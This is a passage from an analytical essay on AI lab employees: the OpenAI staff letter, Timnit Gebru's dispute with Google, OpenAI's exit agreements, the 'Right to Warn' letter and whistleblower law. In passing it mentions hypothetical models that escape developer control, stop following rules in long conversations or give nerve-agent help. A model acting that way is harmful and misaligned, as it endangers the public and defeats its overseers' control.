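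Peer pressure probably added many signatures. About 500 people had signed when the letter became public on Monday morning, and the total passed 700 that day. Some employees later told reporters that they felt pressured to sign and that few of them wanted to work at Microsoft. By the end, fewer than 70 had not signed, and their colleagues could see who they were.

A cascade can produce near-unanimity even if most people have no strong view. Suppose 250 employees would sign whatever anyone else did, another 250 would sign once about a third of the company had, and 200 more would sign once most of it had. All 700 would end up signing, but only the first 250 signatures would show much about the signers' own loyalties. Later signatories may have sensibly thought that OpenAI would collapse if everyone else left, and not wanted to be left there. Microsoft's offer made signing safer, because anyone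 who had to leave would have a job with their old teammates.

This mixture fits the record better than any of the loyalties alone. Attachment to Altman, the team or the mission could have produced the early signatures, and the share sale gave staff more money to lose if the company failed. Fear of being left behind could then explain many of the later signatures. Comparing early and late signatories by length of service and shareholding would help test this explanation, though a secret ballot would have been a better test.

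None of these interpretations depends on loyalty to machine learning as a discipline. Nor were the staff choosing whether to overlook a safety problem they knew about. They signed before either of two accounts of the role of safety in the dismissal appeared. A law firm reviewing the events for OpenAI concluded in March 2024 that concerns about product safety or security had not caused the dismissal. Two months later Helen Toner, one of the directors who voted to dismiss Altman, said he had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes.

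The letter shows that people can threaten to leave an organization because they are attached to it. Many signatories would probably have agreed that OpenAI had "a great deal of personal meaning" for them, and they defied the board, OpenAI's highest authority, to save what they thought of as the company.

### The leverage of people who are hard to replace

Whatever their reasons, the staff got most of what they wanted within days. Belfield (2020), in *Activism by the AI Community*, had already explained why AI workers might succeed in such disputes. He drew on research into labour bargaining, which holds that each side's power depends on how much it can make the other lose by refusing to agree, and on how much loss it can bear itself. AI companies needed highly skilled people whom they could not quickly replace. Google was also sensitive to bad publicity because it relied on the public to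 use its services. The researchers could find similarly well-paid work elsewhere.

Belfield thought that low union membership and non-disclosure agreements worked against AI researchers. But he cited a small survey of British technology workers in which 16 percent of those in AI said they had left a company over products they thought might harm society, compared with 5 percent of all technology workers. Unlike job records, the survey recorded why people left, though they may remember leaving on principle more readily than leaving for a better salary.

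Belfield warned that researchers' leverage would shrink if the supply of researchers caught up with demand, or if the community grew too large to share a culture. The supply has grown. Zeki counted 20,900 researchers and advanced engineers at just ten companies, while the lowest estimate Belfield cited for the whole talent pool was 22,400. The definitions differ, so the comparison is rough. Meta's offers suggest that demand has grown faster than supply, at least for the best-known researchers.

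Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for the careers organization 80,000 Hours, has more recently made a similar case. He argues that AI companies fear their staff will come to see them as "the bad guys", making it harder to keep and hire people. He therefore wants employees to object loudly inside their companies and sometimes to resign and speak in public. He calls the results of such pressure "pretty remarkable" for the effort involved, but also credits the many people at the companies who want to do the right thing. Those people might have made some of the same concessions without fear of resignations, so the concessions alone can't show how much leverage staff have.

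Astral Codex Ten's *AI Company Employees Should Unionize* goes further and recommends forming organizations that could threaten strikes. It argues that if a dozen top researchers threatened to leave, the company would want to negotiate regardless of what labour law required. Organized staff at two labs could also agree to refuse the same dangerous project, so that neither company would have to worry about falling behind the other. But the post predicts that this power will be temporary, because AI systems that do AI research could begin to make the researchers obsolete as soon as next year.

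The OpenAI staff had advantages in 2023 that a safety campaign might lack. Almost all of them signed, and Microsoft wanted to hire them to continue the work they were already doing. A competitor has less reason to hire 700 people who want that work to slow down. The researchers would also need to agree on what was dangerous, and the University College London survey found that their worries varied widely. In September 2026, some lab employees were urging executives to pause development, according to The Irish Times' *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026). Their executives were worried about Chinese competitors and antitrust law, and both OpenAI and Anthropic were planning stock market listings. A public revolt would hurt a company more when it is planning a listing, but employees would also give up more by leaving before the listing.

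A lone researcher with a worrying test result has little of this leverage, because her managers can still launch without her, even if she is valuable.

### When the people who object leave

Being able to find another job easily can also make researchers less likely to object. A researcher who could quickly move to a competitor may leave rather than spend months arguing with her managers, whereas one with nowhere else to go has to argue or put up with the problem. Hirschman also saw the danger that if the people who care most about quality leave first, those who remain will object less strongly.

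Retention figures would not show the loss. Suppose only 20 of the lab's 100 researchers would object to a dangerous launch, and ten of them are among the 20 who leave. The lab's retention rate would be 80 percent, but it would have lost half of the people who would object.

Something like this may have happened at OpenAI. Sutskever and Jan Leike led its Superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI systems smarter than people. Both left in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team. Leike said that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Miles Brundage, who advised the company on its readiness for more advanced AI, left that October, and OpenAI disbanded his team too. Schulman and Weng also left that year. Obsolete found that by April 2025 only two of the staff originally named to the company's safety and security committee still had the same or similar jobs there.

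Not all of these changes were exits, since OpenAI moved one committee member, Aleksander Mądry, to other work. The list also does not show that the people who replaced them objected less. Researchers who leave do not stop caring about safety. Former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic, and their departure may have made the industry as a whole more careful even if it made OpenAI less so. Whether the overall effect is good depends on which company builds the most dangerous system first.

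Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern machine learning, thinks safety-minded staff should quit. In *‘If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies’* (2026), he concedes that they have access to information and resources that outsiders lack, but argues that their work isn't slowing a dangerous race enough and sometimes conflicts with the companies' aim of making the next model easier to ship. He has an interest in their leaving, because he founded LawZero, a nonprofit that is trying to build safer AI and wants to recruit them. His letter, addressed to "the researchers I trained and the ones who trained on my work", is an unusually direct appeal to put loyalty to the profession above loyalty to an employer.

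His argument is strongest for someone whose objections have already failed. A researcher who found a fault ten days before a launch might achieve more by credibly threatening to leave than by leaving, especially if the other three people who ran the test joined her threat. If she takes another job, the model still has the fault, and the lab has one fewer person who knows how to reproduce it.

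## Disputes over publishing research at Google and OpenAI

A researcher who can't stop a launch may still want to publish what she found, as most of the conference authors surveyed in 2019 would expect. But her employer pays for the research and usually has to approve a paper before she submits it. If the employer refuses, she has to decide how much she values the discipline's rules, and an observer can learn more from that decision than from her general opinions. The biologists Stern studied accepted lower salaries to be able to publish, and Timnit Gebru lost her job at Google in a dispute over a paper.

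### Google's review of Gebru's paper

Gebru was co-lead of Google's ethical AI team and was known for research showing that facial recognition was less accurate for women and people of colour. In 2020 she wrote "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" with Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, and several others. The paper was about large language models, the technology behind today's chatbots. Google already used one, BERT, in its search engine.

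Bender gave a draft of the paper to a reporter, and MIT Technology Review's *We read the paper that forced Timnit Gebru out of Google* (2020) describes the four risks it covers. Training large language models uses a great deal of electricity. One 2019 estimate in the draft put the emissions from an especially demanding training method at 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, about what five American cars emit over their lifetimes. The training text contains racist and sexist language, and there is too much of it for anyone to check. Work on ever larger models also draws effort away from systems that might understand language or need less data. Finally, because the models write fluently, people can use them to deceive others.

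Platformer's *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google* printed the main documents in the dispute, an email from each side. Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI research, told staff that the company needs two weeks to review a paper and that the authors had shared the disputed paper a day before the conference deadline. Someone approved it anyway, and the authors submitted it. Reviewers from several departments then decided that it "didn't meet our bar for publication" because it ignored recent research on making large models more efficient and less biased.

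Gebru told a mailing list for women in Google's research group and their allies that she had warned the public relations and policy staff about the paper before writing it, and had sent it to more than 30 researchers for comments. Over two months, the policy staff only asked her for updates. Then a meeting appeared in her calendar two and a half hours before it started, and her manager's manager told her to retract the paper by 27 November. Google would not say who had objected. Her manager could read her the objections from a confidential document, and she said nobody engaged with her detailed reply.

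Both accounts could be accurate, since the policy staff could have known about the paper for two months and still received the finished version a day before the deadline. According to the Wikipedia article *Timnit Gebru*, managers also offered the option of removing the names of all the Google authors instead of withdrawing the paper. The public could then have read the same text, so Google must have been concerned at least partly about having its name on it. A company might not want its name on a paper it thought was poor, or on one that was bad for business.

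### Whether she resigned

Gebru replied with conditions. According to Dean, she wanted to know whom he had consulted and exactly what they had said. The Next Web reported that she would take her name off the paper if Google met her conditions, and would otherwise "work on a last date" for her employment. On 2 December Google told her that it could not meet her conditions and was accepting her resignation immediately. It cut off her email account and cited her message to the mailing list as "inconsistent with the expectations of a Google manager".

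She denied having resigned. In a tweet quoted by Information Age, she said she had asked for "simple conditions" and planned to respond after her vacation.

Timnit Gebru had said she would leave Google on a date to be arranged if it refused her conditions, but Google set the date itself, so neither "resigned" nor "dismissed" describes her departure well. In Hirschman's terms, she threatened exit to strengthen her voice, and Google treated the threat as an exit.

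### Google also appealed to professional standards

Dean defended Google's decision by the discipline's standards, writing that the company's review aimed "to rival peer-reviewed journals" in rigour. Google did not claim that its commercial interests outweighed scientific ones.

Other researchers doubted this explanation. MIT Technology Review found 128 references in the draft, including some of the research on efficiency and bias that Dean said it lacked, although Gebru and her co-authors argued that those efforts had not gone far enough. Bender pointed out that the conference would review the paper anyway. Nicolas Le Roux, a Google researcher in Montreal, said the company had always checked his papers for sensitive material and never for the quality of the literature review.

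Le Roux's account covered only his own papers. But Reuters reported later that December that Google had introduced an extra review for "sensitive topics" that year, and had asked researchers not to cast its technology in a negative light in at least three papers. The report makes a commercial motive more plausible but does not prove that such a motive decided Gebru's case.

The conference accepted the paper and published it in March 2021, three months after Gebru lost her job. The conference's reviewers were the closest the field had to an authority on the paper's scientific merit, and their decision to accept it is evidence against Google's claim about its quality.

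The published version lists four names, but the acknowledgements credit seven people and explain that their employer required some of them to remove their names. By Dean's count, five of the seven worked at Google. Three of those five are not listed, and Margaret Mitchell, who led the team with Gebru, appears as "Shmargaret Shmitchell". The Google researchers made different choices even though they shared a discipline, an employer and a paper. The three who complied may have cared about the field as much as Gebru did but have been less able to afford losing their jobs.

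### What other researchers could do for her

Within two days, more than 1,400 Google employees and 1,900 other people had signed a protest letter. By 8 December more than 4,500 people had signed, including DeepMind researchers and British academics, according to a BBC report quoted in Mind Matters' *Google’s Leading AI Ethics Researcher Fired, Amid Controversy* (2020). About 2,700 employees and 4,300 others eventually signed. The employees were about 2 percent of the workforce, roughly half the share that had signed the Project Maven letter.

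The signatures show that many researchers were willing to publicly support a colleague against a powerful company, but they are a poor measure of professional identity. Most of Gebru's message to the mailing list was about how Google treated women and Black employees, and some people probably signed for that reason. Others may have been thinking of labour rights. Fortune (2020) noted that on the day she left, the US labour board accused Google of illegally dismissing workers who helped organize protests. Gebru wrote that Google had blocked her from "adding your voice to the research community", which is close to a cosmopolitan's complaint, but she was also defending colleagues inside the company.

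FAccT, the conference that published the paper, suspended Google's sponsorship in March 2021. This was a rare case of part of the field penalizing an employer, but a company of Google's size could easily do without sponsoring one conference.

Some employees left Google. AI News (2021) reported that David Baker, an engineering director, had resigned after 16 years, and an engineer named Kannan said the company had crossed a "personal red line". Google dismissed Mitchell in February, saying that she had moved confidential documents out of the company. Samy Bengio, the research manager who had supervised Gebru and publicly supported her, resigned in April. His farewell note did not mention the dispute.

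Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, apologised for the distrust the episode had caused, but critics objected that he had not apologised for what the company did. In February 2021 Google said it would handle sensitive departures differently and tie some executives' performance reviews to diversity goals. It also promised its scientists a clearer review process by mid-year. The pressure changed some procedures, but Google kept the right to refuse a paper.

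Nobody in the discipline could reinstate Gebru, just as the engineering societies could not reinstate the BART engineers. Her reputation helped her more a year later, when she founded an independent research institute. A less famous researcher would have found this much harder.

### Tom Cunningham's departure from OpenAI

Tom Cunningham, an economics researcher, left OpenAI in September 2025. He wrote in a farewell message that his team faced a tension between serious research and acting as the company's "de facto advocacy arm", according to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research*, which drew on a WIRED report. At least one other team member had also left. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light* adds that OpenAI had reportedly become "more guarded" about negative findings, such as data on the jobs AI might replace.

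Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied in a message to staff that the company should not avoid hard subjects. But because it also puts AI into the world, he said, it should build solutions as well as point out problems. This policy is reasonable for a company, but bad for an economist if a finding has to wait until OpenAI has something reassuring to publish with it.

OpenAI has continued to publish on AI's effect on jobs. In its 2026 report *The AI jobs transition framework*, its economists put 18 percent of jobs at high near-term risk from AI, according to National Review's *A More Nuanced Analysis of AI's Effect on Jobs*. Publishing such an uncomfortable number counts against the claim that OpenAI suppresses all bad news about jobs. But the economists also expected reorganization or expansion to be more common than job losses, according to Morningstar, and the report came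 out months after the criticism. It also can't show whether OpenAI held back worse findings.

Cunningham moved to METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. METR has since published his work on measuring what AI agents can do and on whether AI has sped up scientific discovery. His move and continued publishing are consistent with commitment to his profession, but equally consistent with commitment to the AI safety community, which includes METR.

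Miles Brundage's departure a year earlier was similar. Fortune (2024) reported that he had complained of increasingly tight limits on what he could say in published research. But in *Why I’m Leaving OpenAI and What I’m Doing Next*, Brundage accepted that a company may reasonably set some limits and said he had helped write OpenAI's. He called the position essentially his dream job and said he had decided some 12 years earlier to devote his life to something like OpenAI's mission. He may have left because he thought he could serve that mission better elsewhere.

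Researchers also move from academia to AI companies. Hashim, in *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment*, names three economists who had recently left academic jobs for Anthropic or Google DeepMind. An entry-level research economist at Anthropic earns nearly three times the median professor's salary and can study systems that outsiders never see. But she may later find that she can't publish what she learned.

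### Tighter rules at the labs

Google had begun to hold back more of its research by 2023. That May, the Washington Post reported that Dean had told staff the company would share papers only after turning the work into products. In April 2025, the Financial Times article *Google’s DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025) reported further restrictions at DeepMind, including a six-month embargo on certain papers and a requirement for several approvals. The article was based on interviews with seven current and former scientists.

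Counts of published papers give some support to these accounts. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) found some evidence that public AI research fell overall between 2023 and 2024, with a particularly steep drop at DeepMind. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026) found that, at five AI conferences, the share of empirical papers with at least one company author had also fallen since peaking between 2018 and 2021.

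Companies' share of AI papers can fall even when they publish more. If they write 300 of 1,000 papers one year and 400 of 2,000 a few years later, their share drops from 30 to 20 percent. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) found a decline in industry-funded papers after 2020 but warned that this did not necessarily mean companies had become less involved in AI research. Counts of published papers also leave out those that companies blocked.

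### When a blocked paper becomes a safety report

In a publishing dispute, a researcher and her employer disagree about what she may say under her own name. A safety report reveals a danger that others might not know about. Gebru's case was mostly a publishing dispute, because she and her co-authors based their argument on research that was already public. Withdrawing the paper would have deprived the public of an analysis by prominent Google researchers, but it would not have hidden a fault in a Google product. On the public evidence, Cunningham's case was also a publishing dispute, since the press accounts don't identify a specific danger that OpenAI concealed.

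The papers reportedly blocked at DeepMind come closer to safety reports. Sada Elbalad's *DeepMind تؤجل نشر أبحاث الذكاء الاصطناعي لمنح جوجل ميزة تنافسية*, an Egyptian summary of the 2025 revelations, describes two of them. Researchers had found Google's Gemini model less capable and less safe than OpenAI's GPT-4 in one, and security weaknesses in ChatGPT in the other. A person close to DeepMind replied that the company does not block security research, but gives other companies time to fix a weakness before publication.

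Telling OpenAI privately is a good answer for the ChatGPT paper, because it would report the problem to the people best able to fix it, even if the researchers never published. Private reporting does not work for the Gemini paper, because Google already knew about the result. If Google did nothing about it, blocking the paper could also keep the result from outsiders who might act on it.

British law draws a similar line. IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* explains that a contract can't stop a worker from making a protected disclosure. The worker must reasonably believe that the information is in the public interest and tends to show a specified failure, such as a crime or a danger to health and safety. A forecast of job losses would be hard to fit under that definition, much harder than test results showing that a product could injure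 people.

Outside evaluators could receive such results without anyone publishing a paper, but the labs also limit what these evaluators learn. Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* reports that Anthropic has agreed to let METR's staff work with its internal systems and told its own employees to share information with them, except in categories such as model designs. METR said OpenAI had redacted some of the findings it could share from a similar pilot.

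The researcher who found a fault in long conversations could end up in either kind of dispute. If she writes a paper on how to test any model this way and her managers block it, she has lost a publication. If the draft also shows that the model they have just launched fails the test, her managers are keeping a safety problem from its users, and she could take the result to a regulator without the paper. She would find it harder than Gebru did to get other researchers to back her, because they would need to know what she found. Gebru had a co-author with tenure at a university who could give the draft to a reporter, while the other three people who ran this test all work at the researcher's own company.

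## OpenAI's exit agreements and the 2024 "Right to Warn" letter

A researcher whose managers have blocked her finding might resign so that she can talk about it. Until May 2024, people who left OpenAI risked losing shares worth millions of dollars unless they promised never to criticise the company. This kind of promise, called a non-disparagement agreement, goes further than an ordinary confidentiality agreement because it forbids even criticism based on public facts.

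### How the exit papers worked

OpenAI paid its staff partly in "units", which work much like shares. Many employees received more in units than in salary. Because OpenAI was a private company, they could not sell the units on a stock exchange and had to wait for a tender offer, in which a company arranges for its staff to sell to investors.

1. On joining, an employee signed papers saying that she would sign a "general release" within 60 days of leaving or lose her units, including those that had already vested. A general release is usually just a promise not to sue, so few people worried about it.
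2. When she left, OpenAI sent her an agreement that combined the release with a lifelong ban on criticising the company. It also forbade her to say that the agreement existed.
3. She had little time to decide. In two cases that the news site Vox examined, the papers expired after seven days, and OpenAI pushed back when people asked for longer to consult a lawyer.
4. If she refused to sign, or signed and later broke the promise, she could lose all her vested units.

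One former employee refused to sign and hired a lawyer. OpenAI then stopped threatening to cancel his units and told him he could not take part in future tender offers. This could hurt him nearly as much, since units he could never sell would be worth little. But it allowed the company to say truthfully that it had never taken back anyone's vested equity.

Vox revealed the ban on 17 May 2024, in a report quoted by Willison (2024). Sam Altman apologised the next day, saying that OpenAI had never taken back vested equity and that he had not known about the provision. On 22 May Vox published some of the documents, in an article reposted by North County Cruisers. Altman had signed incorporation papers in April 2023 that gave the company broad power to cancel former employees' units or stop them from selling. In *How OpenAI Used Equity to Silence Dissent*, Gizmodo took this as a sign that he had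 known. Altman could have signed the papers without reading them, but Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, had also signed a letter that plainly stated the 60-day rule. Kwon told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that the company had noticed it only about a month earlier.

On 23 May, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested units, whether or not they had signed the exit agreement, according to a memo described by NBC Los Angeles. It removed the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit papers and released former employees from it unless the clause was mutual. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported that most former employees were released. Their confidentiality obligations remained. OpenAI did not promise that critics could take part in tender offers, but a spokesperson said that former employees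 had been able to sell at the same price in the past and that the company did not expect this to change.

### What refusing to sign could cost

Daniel Kokotajlo, who joined OpenAI in 2022 as a governance researcher, resigned in April 2024 because he no longer trusted the company to build very capable AI responsibly. He refused to sign the exit papers, which put his equity at risk. TIME puts that equity at about $2 million, and Kokotajlo estimated that it made up at least 85 percent of his family's net worth. If both figures are right, refusing could have left the family with about $350,000 at most.

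He and his wife decided that his freedom to speak mattered more to them than the shares, and he told OpenAI that he thought the policy was unethical. The company changed its rules the following month and he kept his equity, but he could not have known in April that this would happen.

Like the biologists who accepted lower salaries in order to publish, Kokotajlo was willing to lose money to remain free to criticise OpenAI. His choice suggests that he valued this freedom at least as much as the money he expected to lose, which may have been less than $2 million. For example, if he thought there was an even chance that the company would cancel his units, his expected loss was $1 million.

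What Kokotajlo gave up doesn't show what he was loyal to. He had studied philosophy and worked on governance, so the professional standards of machine learning are not an obvious explanation. *OpenAI #8*, by the blogger thezvi, reproduces a statement in which he appealed to what AI workers owe the public. He also told his former colleagues that he had "much love and respect" for them and hoped they would keep pressing for transparency from the inside. He had lost confidence in the company's leaders but still seemed attached to the people who worked for them.

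Whether departing employees signed the exit agreement also doesn't show who was more principled. According to Vox, most of them gave in. Suppose two people each value their freedom to criticise the company at $1 million. One has $500,000 in vested units and refuses to sign, while the other has $3 million and signs. A count of refusals would make the first look more principled, even though they care equally about speaking. Someone with nothing critical to say could also sign without giving up anything she wanted.

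Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher on OpenAI's Superalignment team, also refused. By his account, which thezvi summarises, he wrote a memo warning that the company's secrets were poorly protected against foreign spies, and sent it to the board after a serious security incident. Human resources gave him a formal warning for this. OpenAI later dismissed him, officially for leaking information in a document he had shared with outside researchers. He says he had removed the confidential parts, and that the company told him the memo was the reason it was dismissing him rather than just warning him. OpenAI has denied that his security concerns led to his dismissal.

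OpenAI offered Aschenbrenner close to $1 million in equity that he was about to qualify for if he signed the exit papers, and he declined. This was a more ordinary bargain than the one Kokotajlo faced, because Kokotajlo would have had to sign to keep equity he already owned.

### The letter of June 2024

Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, on 4 June 2024. They argued that AI companies know things about their systems' dangers that they have little obligation to share, which leaves staff among the few people who can hold them to account. Confidentiality agreements stop staff from doing so, and ordinary whistleblower law is mostly about illegal conduct, whereas many of the risks that worried them broke no law. They asked the companies to commit to four things:

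1. The company will not ban criticism about risks, or punish it by interfering with vested equity.
2. It will set up a verifiably anonymous way to take concerns to the board, to regulators and to an independent organization with relevant expertise.
3. It will let current and former staff raise concerns with the same bodies and with the public, provided that they protect trade secrets.
4. It will not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed. The signatories accepted that staff should use an adequate anonymous process first, once one exists.

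| Signatories | Named | Anonymous | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current OpenAI staff | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Former OpenAI staff | 5 | 2 | 7 |
| Current Google DeepMind staff | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Former Google DeepMind staff | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| All | 7 | 6 | 13 |

All four current OpenAI employees who signed the letter did so anonymously, even though the company had dropped its ban on criticism less than two weeks earlier. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, formerly of Anthropic, was the only current employee of any company to sign openly. He said that he had nothing to warn about at either company, and that he had signed partly to make clear that the letter was not only about OpenAI. The current OpenAI employees had the most to lose, and their anonymity is what one would expect if they feared retaliation, though 13 signatories are too few to prove much.

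The four current OpenAI employees who signed also amounted to only about half a percent of the company's staff the previous November, when nearly everyone signed the letter demanding Altman's return. Signing that letter had helped protect the value of their shares, but the 2024 letter offered no such benefit.

Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, three of the field's most respected researchers, endorsed the letter, much as engineering societies had backed the BART engineers, but they had no more power than those societies to protect anyone's job.

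OpenAI's spokeswoman, Lindsey Held, replied that the company was proud of its safety record, agreed that "rigorous debate is crucial" and would continue to engage with governments and others. The Decoder noted that OpenAI already had an anonymous integrity hotline and had recently formed a safety and security committee, with Altman as a member. The hotline partly met the second request, but staff might reasonably hesitate to take a complaint about Altman's decisions to a committee he sat on. Google declined to comment.

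The signatories gave little detail about what had gone wrong. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* found only one specific complaint from Kokotajlo in the accompanying *New York Times* article. He said some employees believed that Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 in Bing without proper testing. Microsoft denied this but later acknowledged that a small early test had gone ahead without the required review. Platformer suggested that confidentiality agreements might explain why the charges seemed thin. If so, readers could not tell whether a signatory knew of a serious danger or had only a general worry.

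### The case for confidentiality

Joshua Achiam, who worked at OpenAI, told the signatories that they had made a serious mistake. He agreed that industries with serious risks usually develop whistleblower protections. But he thought the fourth request would let safety staff reveal whatever they judged important, and that some of these disclosures could be dangerous. In his view, AI companies had let their staff talk publicly about catastrophe, and even supported it, as long as nobody shared confidential information. He feared that the letter would damage the trust this depended on. As thezvi notes, companies might respond by not hiring people who worry about safety.

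Companies also have commercial reasons for secrecy. LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* points out that if the law protected every disclosure about advanced models, a company could obtain a competitor's secrets by hiring one employee who knew them. Companies would then have less reason to pay for research. Publishing the details of a dangerous capability might also help a hostile government or a criminal reproduce it. According to Transformer, executives worry that companies will become unmanageable if staff can release internal documents whenever they lose an argument.

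These are good reasons to protect model designs and instructions for misusing a model, but they do not justify the ban in OpenAI's exit papers, which also covered opinions and public facts. Achiam himself thought it would have been enough to ask for freedom to discuss risks without revealing confidential material.

The harder disagreement is about dangers that an employee cannot describe without revealing confidential information. Achiam did not want employees to decide alone when to break the rules, but if the company decides, it is judging a complaint against itself. The independent organization proposed in the letter is a sensible solution, because an employee can give an expert enough information to check a danger without making that information public. For instance, the researcher with the faulty model could show an outside evaluator the full test and tell the public only that the model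 stops following certain rules in long conversations.

Critics also doubt that people could get into trouble only for sharing secrets. According to thezvi, current OpenAI staff did not talk in public as though they felt free to say anything that wasn't secret. If Aschenbrenner's account is accurate, OpenAI punished him for telling its own board about a security problem, and no trade secret rule requires such a punishment.

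### What people leave behind now

The amounts at stake have grown. OpenAI's stock pay averaged about $1.5 million per employee in 2025, according to Fortune (2026). That one year's pay is three-quarters of the equity Kokotajlo stood to lose after about two years.

New employees can now leave OpenAI sooner without losing all their shares. Start-ups have usually required employees to stay 12 months before any shares vest. OpenAI cut this to six months in April 2025 and told staff in December that it was ending the waiting period, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI to End Equity Vesting Period for Employees, WSJ Says* (2025). The stated aim was to encourage new employees to take risks in their work. Elon Musk's xAI had made a similar change that summer.

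Suppose a researcher receives $6 million in shares that vest evenly over four years, and resigns after four months because of a safety dispute. She would keep $500,000, unless the company makes employees wait six months before any shares vest, in which case she would leave with nothing. Anthropic still had a six-month wait in September 2026, according to Jacob Coxon, who left the company after four months and spoke to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). He said he no longer had anything to gain from raising Anthropic's valuation. He still had a financial interest in the industry because he owned equity in OpenAI, his previous employer.

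People who leave with vested shares may also have to wait years to sell them. Fortune (2026) describes a former OpenAI researcher, Ho, with about $700,000 in equity that he can't sell until the company has gone public and a further waiting period has ended. Someone in his position has a reason not to hurt the company's value, but the old exit agreements gave people a much stronger reason to stay quiet. Ho could have lost all $700,000 under those terms, while criticism that lowered OpenAI's value by 1 percent would now cost him about $7,000.

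AI workers in the Movchan survey named fear of losing equity as a reason for silence. They could mean unvested shares, which they would lose by leaving for any reason, or vested shares that they think the company might still withhold. Only the second fear comes directly from a company's power to punish critics.

### How OpenAI and Anthropic handle reports

In July 2024 insiders complained that OpenAI's confidentiality agreements seemed to require staff to ask permission before going to a regulator. OpenAI said it had never tried to prevent such reports. That October it became the first major AI company to publish its internal reporting policy. Anthropic followed in December 2025.

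At OpenAI, reports go through the legal team, according to Transformer. The same lawyers would defend the company if the employee who made the report later sued it or went to a regulator, so employees may wonder whose interests the lawyers will put first. Transformer also found the reporting policy very general, with little detail about how the company would protect someone who used it. Most of OpenAI's staff are employed "at will", so the company can dismiss them without giving a reason, and they would then lose any future shares.

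Anthropic had already described a different route in the October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing dangerous capabilities. Staff could anonymously report possible breaches of those rules to the executive in charge of them, and Anthropic promised a way to reach the board if the complaint was about that executive. It also promised that non-disparagement agreements would not stop anyone from raising safety concerns in public. Under this route, reports go to someone who should understand the technical content, but they can cover only breaches of the policy. A researcher with a worrying finding that involves no breach would need a broader channel.

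Under either arrangement, outsiders cannot tell whether people use it or what happens to them afterwards. AIWI compared OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and Mistral and found that none published figures on use or outcomes. The comparison predates Anthropic's policy, and all the companies except OpenAI then disclosed only that they had a policy. AI companies could publish more without revealing secrets. AIWI cites a 2024 study of 70 Dutch companies in which 54 percent published statistics on whistleblowing cases.

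Published statistics would also help show whether loyal employees report problems internally or keep quiet. If a lab said that its staff had made 60 reports in a year, that it had fixed the problem in 25 cases, and that 20 of the people who reported had since left, the public would know more than it could learn from counting resignations. A low number of reports could mean either that there were few problems or that few people trusted the process. A study of nearly two million internal reports at more than 1,000 American companies, which AIWI also cites, found that companies with more reports tended to have fewer lawsuits and smaller government fines.

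### What the law protects

American federal law has no general whistleblower protection for private-sector employees. California, where most frontier labs have their headquarters, forbids employers from punishing anyone who reports a suspected violation of the law to the government or inside the company. According to LawAI, the main weakness in this protection is that it doesn't cover dangerous conduct that is legal. For example, if a company releases a model after its own tests show that users can get it to help make biological weapons, an employee who tells the government is protected only if the release breaks some law.

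California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, partly closes that gap. It protects certain employees who report a specific and substantial danger to the public from a "catastrophic risk", even if the company has broken no other law. The danger must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of one of a few kinds. These include expert-level help with biological or chemical weapons, a serious crime or cyberattack that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight, and a model escaping its developer's control. (LawAI analysed an earlier draft, which set the threshold at more than 100 people.)

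SB 53 also protects reports that a company has violated the act, for example by making a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk. This could matter to the researcher whose managers omitted her finding from a safety report. She has a strong case for protection if she found that the model gives expert help with a nerve agent late in a long conversation, but probably not if she found that it gives bad medical advice, even though that might also hurt people.

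SB 53 protects employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of serious safety incidents, so an engineer in another role who discovers a fault by accident may have no protection. It covers reports to the state attorney general, federal authorities, and managers and colleagues with the authority to investigate, but not reports to journalists. Large developers must provide an anonymous internal channel, give anyone who uses it monthly updates on their report, and pass reports to their directors every quarter. The act does not require developers to publish how many reports they receive, but from 2027 the attorney general must publish anonymised information about the reports that office reviews.

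Illinois has a simpler rule that protects an employee who in good faith reports a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety. It has no billion-dollar threshold and applies to workers in every industry. A rule like this would protect the researcher in both the nerve agent and medical cases.

Trade secret law limits where an employee can take documents. Since 2016, federal law has given immunity to people who disclose trade secrets in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, but only to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The immunity doesn't cover giving them to a newspaper. Broad confidentiality agreements can also deter employees from disclosing information, even when a court would refuse to enforce the agreements, because few employees want to risk a lawsuit.

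The European Union offers wider protection. Its 2019 whistleblowing directive protects people who report breaches of EU law and, in some circumstances, those who go public, for instance when authorities have not acted or the danger is imminent. Transformer reported in late 2025 that the EU had launched a secure tool for reports about AI companies. The directive was due to cover breaches of the EU's AI Act from August 2026. A researcher in California may be able to send a report through the tool, but European law would protect her much less if her American employer dismissed her.

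Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 with some bipartisan support. It would protect AI workers across the United States who report substantial dangers to public safety, even if the danger breaks no law, and would stop employers from using contracts to remove that protection. In late 2025 Transformer described it as unlikely to pass soon, partly because the Trump administration was focused on stopping states from regulating AI. There is no sign that Congress has passed it since.

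### What a stock market listing would change

Anthropic was still planning its stock market listing in September 2026, and nothing suggests that its shares had begun trading by early October. The plan alone did not give its staff new legal protection or a public market in which to sell their shares.

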